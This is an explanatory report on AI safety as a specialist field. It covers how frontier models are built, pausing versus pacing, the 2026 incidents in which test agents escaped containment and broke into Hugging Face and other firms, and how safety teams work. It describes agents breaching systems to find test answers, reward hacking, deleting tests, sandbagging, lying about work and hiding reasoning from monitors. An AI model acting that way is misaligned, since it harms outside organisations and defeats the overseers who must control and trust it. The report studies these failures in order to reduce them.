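# AI safety as a specialist field, and how AI risk can be reduced without halting development

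## The risks and the responses in dispute

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Much of the current argument about it concerns frontier models, the general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time, and the frontier developers that make them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment begun under a mandate from governments at a 2023 summit, reports that at least 700 million people use the leading systems every week and that real-world evidence for several of the risks is growing. People who take those risks seriously still disagree about whether managing them requires a separate profession, and about whether anyone can manage them while companies keep building stronger models.

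### How a frontier model is made

A model is stored as a file of numbers called weights, each of which sets the strength of a connection between two units in a large network. A training procedure, not a programmer, sets the weights by adjusting them slightly whenever the network's output misses the target. Anyone with the file and enough computer chips can run the model.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers an enormous collection of text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and trains the network to predict it. The run takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer can intervene at this stage by removing dangerous knowledge from the data before training. A government can regulate the chips,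 because a run of this size needs so many of them. Regulating chips is becoming less effective, though, as developers learn to spread training across many sites and to copy abilities cheaply from existing models.

Reinforcement learning follows, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Either way, it only approximates what the developer wants. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a boat-racing game in which the trained player kept collecting the same targets and never finished the course. Researchers call this reward hacking. It is one failure of alignment, the degree to which a model does what its developers and users intend, including when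 nobody is watching. The developer can intervene by changing what the grader rewards, monitoring the step-by-step reasoning that many current models write as they work, or halting the run.

The next stage is internal use, when employees put the model to work on the company's own software and research and test what it can do. They often run it as an agent, meaning that the model is connected to tools such as a web browser and uses them to carry out a long task under little supervision. Outsiders see very little of this stage, and tests may run with fewer protections than the public version has. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the company leaves out its usual safeguards in such tests to measure what the underlying model can do, and that this is safe only if the test environment contains the model properly. Possible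 interventions at this stage include containment, limits on what an agent can reach, live monitoring and access for outside assessors.

A developer can release a model as closed or open-weight. Users of a closed model send requests to servers that the developer controls, so the developer can filter requests and answers, look for abuse, or withdraw the model. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights. Users can then remove the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody monitors it, and the developer cannot recall it. A rule that takes effect only at release does not cover the earlier stages, where harm can begin.

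### Misuse, loss of control and theft

Misuse means deliberately using a model to do harm. For example, a criminal might have a model search a company's software for weaknesses and write the code to exploit them. Bengio and colleagues report that criminal groups and state-associated attackers already use general-purpose AI in their operations. The evidence is less direct for biological weapons. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices build such weapons. Their decision reflects uncertainty and does not establish that a novice could have succeeded.

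Loss of control means that an AI system operates outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. For example, an agent might copy itself onto computers its developer does not know about and keep working after the developer has tried to shut it down. A poorly aligned model with enough skill could do this without a malicious person's involvement. On evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems of the time lacked the capabilities for it. By August 2026, OpenAI was writing that current capabilities "present the possibility of loss-of-control incidents". The two statements do not quite conflict. The incidents of 2026 involved some of the abilities that a lasting loss of control would require, but none met the full definition because the developers regained control.

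Theft means that someone copies a model's weights without permission. A foreign intelligence service that broke into a developer's network and took the weights would have the model permanently, without the filters on the developer's servers, much as if the developer had published the weights. A rival can reproduce some of a model's abilities without a break-in through distillation, which trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Most of the harm from theft comes through the other two risks, because people whom the developer's safeguards would have stopped can now use the model. Theft also complicates any plan to halt development, because a stolen model can stay in use whatever its original developer does.

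### Four responses that people confuse

| Response | Training of more capable models | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying on as now | Companies train at the speed they choose | Companies keep the measures they have, most of them voluntary |
| Mitigation while development continues | Companies train at the speed they choose | Developers or governments add measures |
| Pacing | Companies train more slowly than they could | Safety work sets the speed |
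| Pause | Training stops, for a fixed time or until stated conditions hold | Safety work goes on with existing models |

Carrying on as now means keeping existing safeguards but adding no new limits. Those safeguards include documents that twelve companies published or updated in 2025, setting out how they plan to manage the risks of stronger models. President Donald Trump opposed new limits in September 2026, saying he worried more about the United States losing its lead over China, as ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reported.

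Mitigation is any measure that makes harm less likely or less severe without ending the activity that causes it, as a seat belt does for driving. Developers increasingly combine such measures across training, deployment and later monitoring, a strategy that the Second Key Update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls defence-in-depth. The strategy is attractive because, if three safeguards each miss one attack in ten and their misses are independent, only one attack in a thousand gets past all three. The assumption of independence is weak, however, because a single decision to switch the safeguards off for a test removes all three at once.

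Pacing means deliberately slowing development, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes legislation based on five principles. Three of them (risk assessments, testing and auditing, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies) are mitigation measures. The other two are a general pacing of the frontier and a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work of building more capable successors. Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has a commercial stake in the answer, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that companies could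 build it safely.

A pause would stop the training of more capable models, though people could go on using existing ones. People use the word loosely. In The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving*, Gabriela Ramos, a former UNESCO official, describes Amodei's plan first as a slowdown and later as a pause, though he rejects a pause. OpenAI used the word for a temporary halt to some of its own training runs after July 2026, while smaller runs continued, which this report calls pacing. Ramos also objects that companies should not be the only ones to assess the risks of products they profit from, which applies whatever the speed of development.

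Pacing and a pause differ in whether development continues by default, though they can look similar because a speed limit may halt a company's development for months. Under pacing, development continues unless a check fails, whereas a pause keeps it stopped until the term runs out or somebody shows that the conditions for resuming are met. A pause therefore puts the burden of proof on the developer.

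### What "proportionate" means

A response is proportionate when its cost and strictness match how likely and how severe the harm is. If a measure lowers the probability of a harm by Δp, and the harm would cost H, the expected benefit is Δp × H, and the measure is worth having when it costs less than that.

Suppose, hypothetically, that a cyberattack would cost $100 billion and a safeguard would cut its yearly probability from 2% to 1%. The safeguard would save an expected $1 billion a year, so it would be worth paying for at $200 million a year but not at $5 billion. A sceptic who agrees about the damage but puts the probabilities at 0.2% and 0.1% would expect to save only $100 million a year, and would reject the safeguard at either price.

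A proportionate response can therefore be strict. Someone who thinks advanced AI has a real chance of killing most of humanity can run the same calculation and arrive at a pause, while someone who thinks the chance is negligible arrives at light rules. They disagree about the inputs, which are hard to estimate for a new technology because there is little past experience to draw on. The formula also leaves out whether a harm is reversible, which determines whether society can recover, learn from it and adjust its rules.

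### The agent incidents of 2026

Over several days in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skill escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI concluded that they were mainly looking for test answers so they could cheat. They ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers, downloaded four private code repositories and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI itself, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed its part on 21 July and brought in outside investigators.

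Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and reported on 30 July that Claude models had entered three organisations' systems, in the worst case reaching several hundred rows of live data. One model stopped when it concluded that its target was real, but an older one continued. Meta confirmed a breach in August after Jyoti Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that a Meta model had altered another company's systems. In September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, and said the model had stopped before doing further damage. The Anthropic, Meta and Google tests involved the outside firm Irregular, and the models had internet access by mistake.

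In the Australian case, the last to surface, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, on 18 June and read non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The company learnt of the breach in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach later that month and that his deputy called the impact "relatively minor".

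### Two questions that evidence can bear on

The known damage was modest, so a response in proportion to that damage alone would be too. OpenAI called the July break-in a "warning shot", a claim about what similar agents could do next time. By October the company had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

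AI safety specialists are people whose main job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of AI systems, not to make them more capable. The case for a separate field of such specialists is weak if ordinary engineers and security staff catch these failures equally well, but strong if the failures keep involving things that only specialists look for. The events of July offer some support for both views. Security staff treated an early sign of trouble as a conventional fault, repaired it and let testing resume without understanding what the agents had been doing. However, a different team inside OpenAI had seen forbidden internet access in late May, and the significance of what it saw did not reach the people running the response. Expertise would have helped staff interpret the early sign, but it would not have fixed the failure to communicate unless the experts also had a way to reach someone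 who could stop the tests.

People disagree about whether specialists, regulation and independent oversight (scrutiny by people whom the developer does not control and who can report what they find) can reduce the risks while development continues, or whether only a pause can. The relevant evidence is whether safeguards work, whether companies keep them switched on when they are burdensome, and whether they still work on stronger models. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public product can cut its models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold in the same kind of test, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff over a day before the breach. These are the company's own figures, worked out in hindsight. Supporters of mitigation can cite them as proof that effective tools exist, while supporters of a pause can answer that a leading developer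 had many of these tools and did not use them where they were needed. California's attorney general makes a similar charge in a lawsuit that alleges 80 incidents of lost control and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The case for mitigation will be stronger if legal duties and outside inspection get developers to run such protections during internal testing and breaches become rarer as models grow stronger, but breaches that continue with the protections running would support a pause.

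## Is AI safety a field of its own?

An AI safety specialist could have interpreted the early warning at OpenAI better than its security staff did only if the specialist knew something they did not. A distinct field usually has problems that neighbouring fields do not work on, methods for solving them, a way to train newcomers, and a standard that lets outsiders tell an expert from an enthusiast. AI safety has its own problems and methods, but its training is informal and its standards of expertise are weak.

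Scalable oversight is a problem in AI safety that a network engineer ordinarily has no reason to study. It means supervising a model whose work the supervisor cannot check unaided. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes how researchers approach it. In a method called debate, a model defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself. A person who could not have judged the answer alone then judges which system won. To test such a method, researchers pick a task that the model does better than the supervisor but worse than a human expert. The supervisor uses the method to get good work out of the model, and the expert checks the result. The researchers hope that a method that passes this test will also work where no expert exists.

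Training and standards are less settled. Fellowship programmes partly fill the role that degrees fill in other fields, and one of them, MATS, has led more safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences than any other safety organisation. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, who had worked in the area for an average of 4.4 years. Anyone may use the title of AI safety researcher, since it requires no generally recognised licence or examination.

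Harding and Kirk-Giannini apply a looser test, under which a field is any recognisably cohesive community that studies a subject. AI safety easily passes this test. They care where the field's boundaries lie because those boundaries affect what researchers read, whose work gets funded and which experts politicians consult.

### A broad definition and two narrow ones

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend what they call the Safety Conception. On this view, a project counts as AI safety research if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They think most researchers would agree if asked, but that in practice many researchers and organisations use one of two narrower definitions.

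| Definition | What belongs to the field | Example of work left out |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Conception | Any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems | Whether a machine's authority over people can be legitimate |
| Catastrophic Conception | Work on catastrophic risks from future systems | Present-day bias in hiring software |
| Engineering Conception | Work that applies the methods of safety engineering to AI | Philosophical arguments about whether capable agents would seek power |

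They then ask which definition would be best to adopt, and judge each by whether it explains why existing safety research belongs together and whether using it would reduce harm.

They make a good case on explanation. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and much of it has no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained them. A definition that puts those two failures in different fields hides their common cause. The Engineering Conception has the opposite problem. It would exclude some of the field's founding arguments because of their methods.

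Harding and Kirk-Giannini's argument about harm is less secure. They compare a community that ranks projects only by how much harm each would prevent with communities that do the same under a restriction, so the unrestricted community prevents more harm almost by definition. Real funders cannot know in advance how much harm a project will prevent, so they rely on rules of thumb. If funders tend to neglect catastrophes because none has happened yet, a community that automatically gave catastrophic risks priority might prevent more harm than one that judged every project on its merits but judged badly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that, under their definition, work on catastrophic risks would still come first if it deserved to, but this holds only for a community that can tell which work deserves to come first.

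They do have a more practical point, which is that defining safety research by the Catastrophic Conception works as a form of gatekeeping. Two teams could run nearly the same experiment on a current model, and only the team that described its result as a lesson about future systems would count as doing safety research. The people most likely to add that description already accept the Catastrophic Conception.

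Harding and Kirk-Giannini consider the objection that their broad definition of AI safety is trivial. They reply that it excludes research that is not mainly about reducing harm, such as work on who may legitimately hold power over whom, on justice for people whom an AI system has already harmed, or on using AI to improve political representation. This answers the objection, but a definition can exclude plenty of work and still fail to identify a specialist skill. The Safety Conception groups research by purpose, so a lawyer who drafts liability rules, an economist who studies job losses and a researcher who traces a model's internal computations would all belong to the field, though none of them could do another's job. Medicine is similar, in that its practitioners share a purpose but a heart patient needs a cardiologist. The broad definition is therefore useful for deciding who should attend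 a conference or advise a parliament, but a developer hiring someone to examine a model needs narrower categories, such as scalable oversight, tests for dangerous abilities, and interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings.

The ambiguity affects law. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which counted discrimination as a safety matter, with a 2024 California bill that concentrated on mass casualties and very large financial damage. A model could satisfy either document and fail the other. Wang calls AI safety a boundary object, an idea that lets different groups cooperate without agreeing on what it means. This helps people form coalitions, but an inspector who has to pass or fail a model needs a more precise definition.

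### The methods safety engineers already have

Engineers of aircraft and power stations can object that safety science existed long before language models. The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) describes two communities that were using the name "AI safety" with little contact. One consisted of safety engineers, who set requirements for autonomous machines and gathered evidence that the machines met them. The other was newer and worried about the consequences of machines more intelligent than people.

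In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) take the older discipline of safety engineering as their baseline. Safety engineers consider a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. Unlike AI safety, the discipline has agreed standards, which build on this definition. The international standard IEC 61508 covers safety-related electronic systems in general, and ISO 26262 covers road vehicles. Compliance often serves as evidence that a company has met its legal duties. Engineers in many industries also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The practice began in the British nuclear industry more than sixty years ago.

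Fearnley and Habli argue that, compared with that baseline, the meaning of safety has gradually widened. It now covers new kinds of harm, including systemic injustice and human extinction, as well as milder harms, such as damage to a user's mood. To a safety engineer, then, extinction risk and algorithmic bias are both late additions, although many people regard extinction risk as the core of AI safety. Fearnley and Habli decline to say whether the expansion is good overall. They expect it to help by making developers state which harms a safety case covers, but they also report a complaint by the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas that governments at the 2023 AI safety summit stretched "safety" to cover "pretty much all values under the sun".

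In *Risk of What?*, Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham (2025) propose a compromise in which engineers would add psychological harm to their remit but leave out systemic harms, because current safety methods cannot handle them. This would define the field's limits by its methods, whereas Harding and Kirk-Giannini define them by its purpose. The compromise keeps the specialism coherent but leaves real harms for others to address.

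*Integrating machine learning into safety-critical systems* (Dietterich, 2025) describes the traditional procedure for engineering safe systems, using a heavy truck on a freeway as one example. Engineers first define the conditions in which the truck will operate. They divide those conditions into scenarios, such as joining traffic in the rain, and list what could go wrong in each, which is called hazard analysis. They estimate how likely and how severe each harm is, and identify the level of risk that society will accept, which Dietterich puts at one death in 100 million hours for the truck. Then they design the truck to meet that level and test whether it does.

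The procedure is hard to apply to a general-purpose model from the first step, because nobody can define the conditions in which the model will operate. The same model may draft a contract and search a company's network. Engineers cannot list every scenario, so they cannot know whether their tests cover the ones that will arise. Dietterich adds that frequent technical advances change what the system can do, and that the organisations and regulators that should keep it safe are poorly developed. The procedure is much better suited to narrow applications, such as a model that only reads X-rays.

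Dietterich also describes another approach, from the engineer Nancy Leveson, that treats safety as continuous control. Staff, regulators and elected officials keep a system within safe limits as conditions change, and they count anomalies and near misses because these can reveal a new kind of failure before it hurts anyone. This approach fits the events at OpenAI fairly well. An airline safety manager would recognise the failure to pass on the May warning without knowing anything about language models. Such a manager would find it harder to work out what the agents were trying to do, because ordinary machines do not look outside a test for its answers, as these agents did. Established safety methods therefore seem to apply better to the organisation around a model than to the model itself.

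### Cybersecurity as a model

Cybersecurity is a specialist field, and its specialists work for banks, hospitals and shops as well as software companies. One practitioner estimates that smaller firms employ roughly one to one and a half of them for every hundred staff. Cloud providers secure their data centres, while their customers are responsible for what they put there. US banking regulators applied a similar principle to statistical models in 2011, after the financial crisis. Each bank must manage the risk that a model it uses is wrong, even if it bought the model, and must have people independent of the model's builders challenge it.

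AI safety could spread in the same way. Many failures appear only when an organisation connects a model to real records and gives it permission to act. The hospital, not the developer, knows which patients a triage tool will see, for example. If safety work spread this way, most specialists would eventually work for ordinary employers, as most security staff do.

The comparison with cybersecurity does not hold for the stages before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were under test inside OpenAI, and no customer's safety team could have stopped them. Interpretability research also needs the model's weights, which the makers of closed models do not share. Nor does skill in cybersecurity bring skill in AI safety. A team that protects passwords well may not know how to tell whether the triage tool disadvantages one group of patients. Cybersecurity is a good argument against keeping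 every specialist at a handful of developers, but it does not show that those developers could do without them.

### The divide between safety and ethics

The broad field that Harding and Kirk-Giannini want would have to join AI ethics and AI safety researchers, who mostly work separately. Ethics researchers study bias, fairness, privacy and accountability, usually in systems already in use. Some of them argue that attention to speculative catastrophes takes money and talent away from people AI is harming now. Some safety researchers reply that calls for justice or inclusion are too vague for an engineer to build into a model.

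Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how far apart AI safety and AI ethics research are. They gathered 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025, searched them for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and had a language model discard papers on other topics, which left 6,442. They labelled each paper and author by the balance of safety and ethics keywords, linked co-authors, and kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

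In this network, 83.1% of collaborations were between people from the same community. The rate was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. Both are lower than the overall rate because a collaboration between the two communities counts once in the total but lowers the rate for each community. Roytburg and Miller found weaker separation when they shuffled the community labels at random, or rewired the links while keeping each author's number of collaborators the same.

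The result is solid as far as it goes, but safety and ethics researchers are not two closed camps. Roytburg and Miller label 51% of the authors in the network as having a mixed record. The three percentages are consistent only if every collaboration is within safety, within ethics, or between the two, so the calculation appears either to leave out the mixed authors or to assign them to a side. The divide also looks milder when measured by distance in the network. Five steps from co-author to co-author are enough to connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. But they connect only 15.0% of pairs within ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly more remote from one another than from safety researchers.

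Roytburg and Miller also stress that few people connect the safety and ethics communities. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the two. The figure is still 52.9% when the community labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from the general tendency of scientific collaboration to run through a few prolific people, and little of it from the divide between safety and ethics. Co-authorship is also a strict measure of contact, since researchers can read and use each other's work for years without writing a paper together.

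Researchers may be divided by method as much as by subject. Bo and colleagues found that technical researchers collaborated across disciplines less than others and placed less value on studies of human subjects, even though all groups of respondents agreed that such studies are useful. They recruited mainly through a conference meant to bring the communities together, so their sample probably understates the divide. The divide matters because a developer that wants to know whether a chatbot makes lonely people more dependent on it needs researchers who can run experiments on people, and a field made up of programmers will have too few of them.

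### What AI experts know about safety

The case for separate AI safety specialists would be weaker if competent machine-learning researchers already knew the field's central ideas. Field (2025) tested this in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, and 111 experts took part. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety.

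Respondents rated how well they knew certain terms. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Sixty-three percent of respondents had never heard of this term or had only heard of it. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, but only 33% for the alignment problem in general.

Unfamiliar terms are common in any science, though. In the same survey, 43% knew no more than that about empirical risk minimisation and 41% about Markov random fields, both specialised terms within machine learning. People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Most respondents did not know the term instrumental convergence, but 51% agreed that drives towards self-preservation will emerge in sufficiently advanced systems, which is much of what the term means.

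Field suspects that scepticism about AI risk comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. This fits the finding that 15% of survey respondents familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.23) with rejecting the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, explaining about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation may also run the other way, since people who worry about a danger read about it. Field asked respondents to read a short passage, usually a warning about advanced technology, and their opinions hardly changed. One passage is a weak test, and only 87 people got that far in the survey, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics lack information.

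The survey's sample limits what it can show. About one person in ten replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. The safety group had only about ten people, most of whom Field recruited through the fellowship that funded the study. The survey does suggest that people trained in machine learning do not necessarily know about safety research. But it cannot show that people with this knowledge would prevent more accidents than people without it, which is the evidence most needed to justify having specialists. The safety researchers also knew less than the others about the more difficult machine-learning concepts, which matters because specialists who cannot understand how a model works would be of little use to the people building it.

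### Counting the papers and the people

Safety has become a normal topic in machine learning. A count released in 2026 covered all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) had accepted since 2019. A language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts, with work on fairness and on factual reliability in separate categories. Safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 (nine papers) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 papers, not including that year's NeurIPS).

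The researchers also searched the counted papers for links to a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. They found such links for 5 of the 9 papers in 2019 (56%) and 150 of the 954 they could retrieve for 2026 (16%). A share of nine papers means little, and the search missed perhaps a tenth of the affiliations, but the direction is credible. The dedicated community's output grew from 5 papers a year to 150, while the number of papers from everyone else grew much faster.

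This could mean that the field is maturing, because outsiders now find its problems worth their time, or that it is dissolving into machine learning. The subjects of the papers help to show which. The count includes 657 papers on interpretability, 457 on methods of alignment training, and 298 on adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to make a model fail. A company that wants a reliable product has its own reasons to fund much of this work. By contrast, the count includes 34 papers on scheming and deception, and 9 on control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its users. These numbers understate the work on such subjects, because specialists publish a lot of it outside conferences. Even so, mainstream researchers seem to have taken up the parts of safety that overlap with making models work well, and left the rest largely to specialists. Statistics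 is a precedent for a field that spreads into others and remains a specialty, since nearly every science now uses it and universities still train statisticians.

The number of specialists depends heavily on who counts as one. A 2025 estimate put the total at about 1,100 full-time workers, up from 400 in 2022, with 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The estimate was made by listing organisations and guessing how many people at each worked on safety. It therefore leaves out most people who do safety research at organisations without a safety label, including many university researchers, and it has few entries for China. It listed 40 technical staff at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI, but no policy staff at Anthropic. It may also overcount in places, as a member of one research centre with 25 people on the list thought only about a quarter of the centre's work was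 relevant.

There seems to be no newer estimate on the same basis. Extrapolating from that estimate's growth rate of 21% a year gives about 750 technical staff in late 2026. Roytburg and Miller's data contain 9,634 authors who have published only safety papers. Even allowing for their broad choice of keywords and for students who wrote one paper and moved on, far more people have contributed to safety research than work on it full time. A government that wants to hire experienced specialists, or to staff an outside body that inspects developers, has to recruit from the smaller, full-time group.

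### Safetywashing

Growth in safety research would be less reassuring if some of it were ordinary product development labelled as safety work, which critics call safetywashing. Fearnley and Habli, citing Ren and colleagues, define safetywashing as presenting improvements in a model's general capabilities as advances in safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini use the word for a related tactic, in which a developer talks about safety in the distant future while resisting effective regulation now.

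A developer can easily relabel general progress as safety progress without being dishonest. For example, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) might score a model on how often it gives correct medical advice. A larger model knows more medicine and scores higher, so its developer can truthfully report a better score on a safety test. But the developer has done only what it would have done anyway, and the same model may be better at helping someone make a poison. When safety and general ability rise together on a test, nobody can use that test to judge whether safety work is keeping pace. Fearnley and Habli report a warning from Ren and colleagues that conflating safety with general ability obscures which benchmarks safety needs and makes it hard to weigh safety against other goals.

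The counts of papers cannot show how common this relabelling is, because they are based on titles and abstracts, where a relabelled project would look like any other. The large number of papers on alignment training is at least consistent with the charge, because the same techniques that make a model less harmful also make it more helpful and easier to sell.

Such work can reasonably be defended. Better brakes improve a car as a product and also save lives. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition allows a project to belong to several fields at once, so a project that is useful to a developer can still count as AI safety. This defence holds for research that reduces harm beyond what a more capable model would have achieved by itself, which researchers can check by comparing models of similar general ability, with and without the technique. It does not cover a developer that cites a rising score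 without making that comparison. Judging the difference requires someone who understands the benchmark and has no stake in the result, and a job in AI safety does not guarantee that expertise or independence.

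## What safety specialists do inside AI companies

Safety specialists at a frontier developer start work on a model before it is trained and continue after it is released. Some only advise the people building the model, while others can halt the work by withholding approval. A hypothetical coding agent, which a developer wants to train in the autumn and sell in the new year, shows what they do at each step.

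### One model from training to release

The specialists begin with threat modelling. They write down who could use an AI agent to do harm, how the agent could do harm by itself, and what steps each harm would require. For example, a thief who wants to use the agent to rob a bank needs it to find a weakness in the bank's software and write code that exploits it. The thief also has to get past the filters on the developer's servers. The specialists can then look for ways to test or block each step. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2022) suggests that companies look for threats in lists of known risks, databases of past incidents and scenario exercises.

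Next they check what training will reward. OpenAI's 2026 guidelines on documenting safety before a frontier training run, summarised in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, include automated and manual reviews of training data, adjustments to the graders, and a study of earlier runs. If a grader rewards the coding agent whenever a program passes its tests, specialists look for ways the agent could pass without repairing the program, such as deleting the tests. The guidelines also rule out training on the model's written reasoning. A model that loses points for writing "I will delete the tests" may learn to delete them without writing it down, and anyone monitoring its reasoning would then get no warning.

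Capability tests measure the most the agent could do, so specialists switch off its safeguards, give it tools and let it try repeatedly, as an attacker would. If it breaks into a practice network in 5% of attempts, 50 independent attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. A test that allowed only one attempt would make a dangerous agent look nearly harmless. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) lists other ways such tests mislead. A company may never test for a particular ability, or may test it in unrealistic conditions. Staff who want to release the model may play down a worrying result. A sufficiently capable model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

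Alignment tests measure what the agent does when it has a choice. Petri, an open-source tool, simulates multi-turn conversations that tempt a model to misbehave. A tester might give the coding agent a task it cannot finish and check whether it admits this. Rare failures are hard to catch this way. If the agent lies about its work once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks has about a 10% chance of catching a lie, but if customers gave it a million tasks a day, it would lie about 100 times daily.

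Companies use the results to choose safeguards, such as further training, filters or limits on what the agent can access. Some of this work focuses more on the user than on the model. Andrea Vallone led research at OpenAI on how a model should respond to someone who shows signs of emotional dependence on it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*.

Once employees start using the agent, specialists monitor its actions and investigate alarms. After an incident they contain the agent, look for the cause and decide whom to tell. OpenAI's guidelines call for a stronger response to more severe incidents, followed by a written review and public disclosure. Mowshowitz objects that the guidelines do not count a harmful attempt as an incident if a safeguard blocked it. The objection is sound, because a blocked attempt is a near miss of the kind that would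 count under Leveson's approach to safety.

Finally, the specialists report the test results and the remaining risks, and recommend releasing the agent, restricting it or holding it back. Whether anyone has to act on this advice depends on how the company is organised.

### Three lines of defence

Banks face a similar problem, because the people who understand a risky product best are often those who profit from selling it. Many banks use a design called three lines of defence. The people who build and sell a product are responsible for its risks. A risk team helps them manage those risks and challenges their judgement. Internal audit, which is independent of senior management, checks the work of both and reports to the board. The design spread after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. In a 2015 survey that Schuett cites, 75% of the internal audit professionals who had heard of the design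 said their organisation followed it.

Under this design, the research lead would be responsible for the coding agent's safety, and a single executive would be responsible above the lead, since Schuett warns that sharing the responsibility among several executives can dilute it. The risk function might object that the research lead's tests were too easy. Internal auditors would examine how the company chose its tests, sit in on meetings where staff interpreted the results, and perhaps hire outsiders to attack the agent. The head of internal audit would then tell the board how far to trust the risk estimate it gets from the chief risk officer. The board needs this because most of its members work part-time and depend on what executives tell them.

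Some safety specialists belong outside the risk function. Schuett observes that technical safety teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management, and thinks companies should generally avoid giving them that job. A specialist who trains a coding agent to refuse criminal requests is helping to build it, so someone else should judge whether the training worked.

Schuett's case for internal audit at AI developers is strongest for commitments that are expensive to keep. When he wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published commitments to pause development if their safeguards were inadequate for a model's abilities. Because a pause would be very expensive, the people applying the commitment had a strong incentive to decide that the safeguards were good enough. An auditor whose career did not depend on the launch could check their reasoning. Internal auditors could also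 receive complaints from an engineer whose manager had threatened to fire her for raising a concern. Schuett concluded from public information that frontier developers had not set up internal audit. He had noted earlier that the big technology companies did have internal audit teams, but that these mostly neglected AI's risks to society.

There is little evidence that the three lines of defence model works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The closest evidence covers only internal audit. For example, a survey of 37 audit heads at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of other units, though the perceived fall may not be real. Critics say that risk staff are often too close to the people making profits and lack the expertise to challenge them. Auditors can also side with management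 or arrive too late.

Internal audit at an AI developer is better suited to finding weak procedures than to stopping an agent that is already misbehaving. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so within days, faster than most audits could respond, but an audit months earlier might have caught the weak monitoring and poor communication behind the incident.

### Separate teams and specialists in product teams

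A company can put its safety specialists in a department of their own or assign them to the teams that build each model.

| | Separate safety team | Specialists in product teams |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | They compare many models but depend on the builders for details | They know the code, the data and the shortcuts the builders took |
| Independence | Their own managers decide their pay and promotion | They may report to the person whose deadline they threaten |
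| Speed | Their review adds a step and can delay a launch | They can fix a problem on the day they find it |
| Power to stop a release | The company can give them a formal veto | They usually have to persuade the product's manager |

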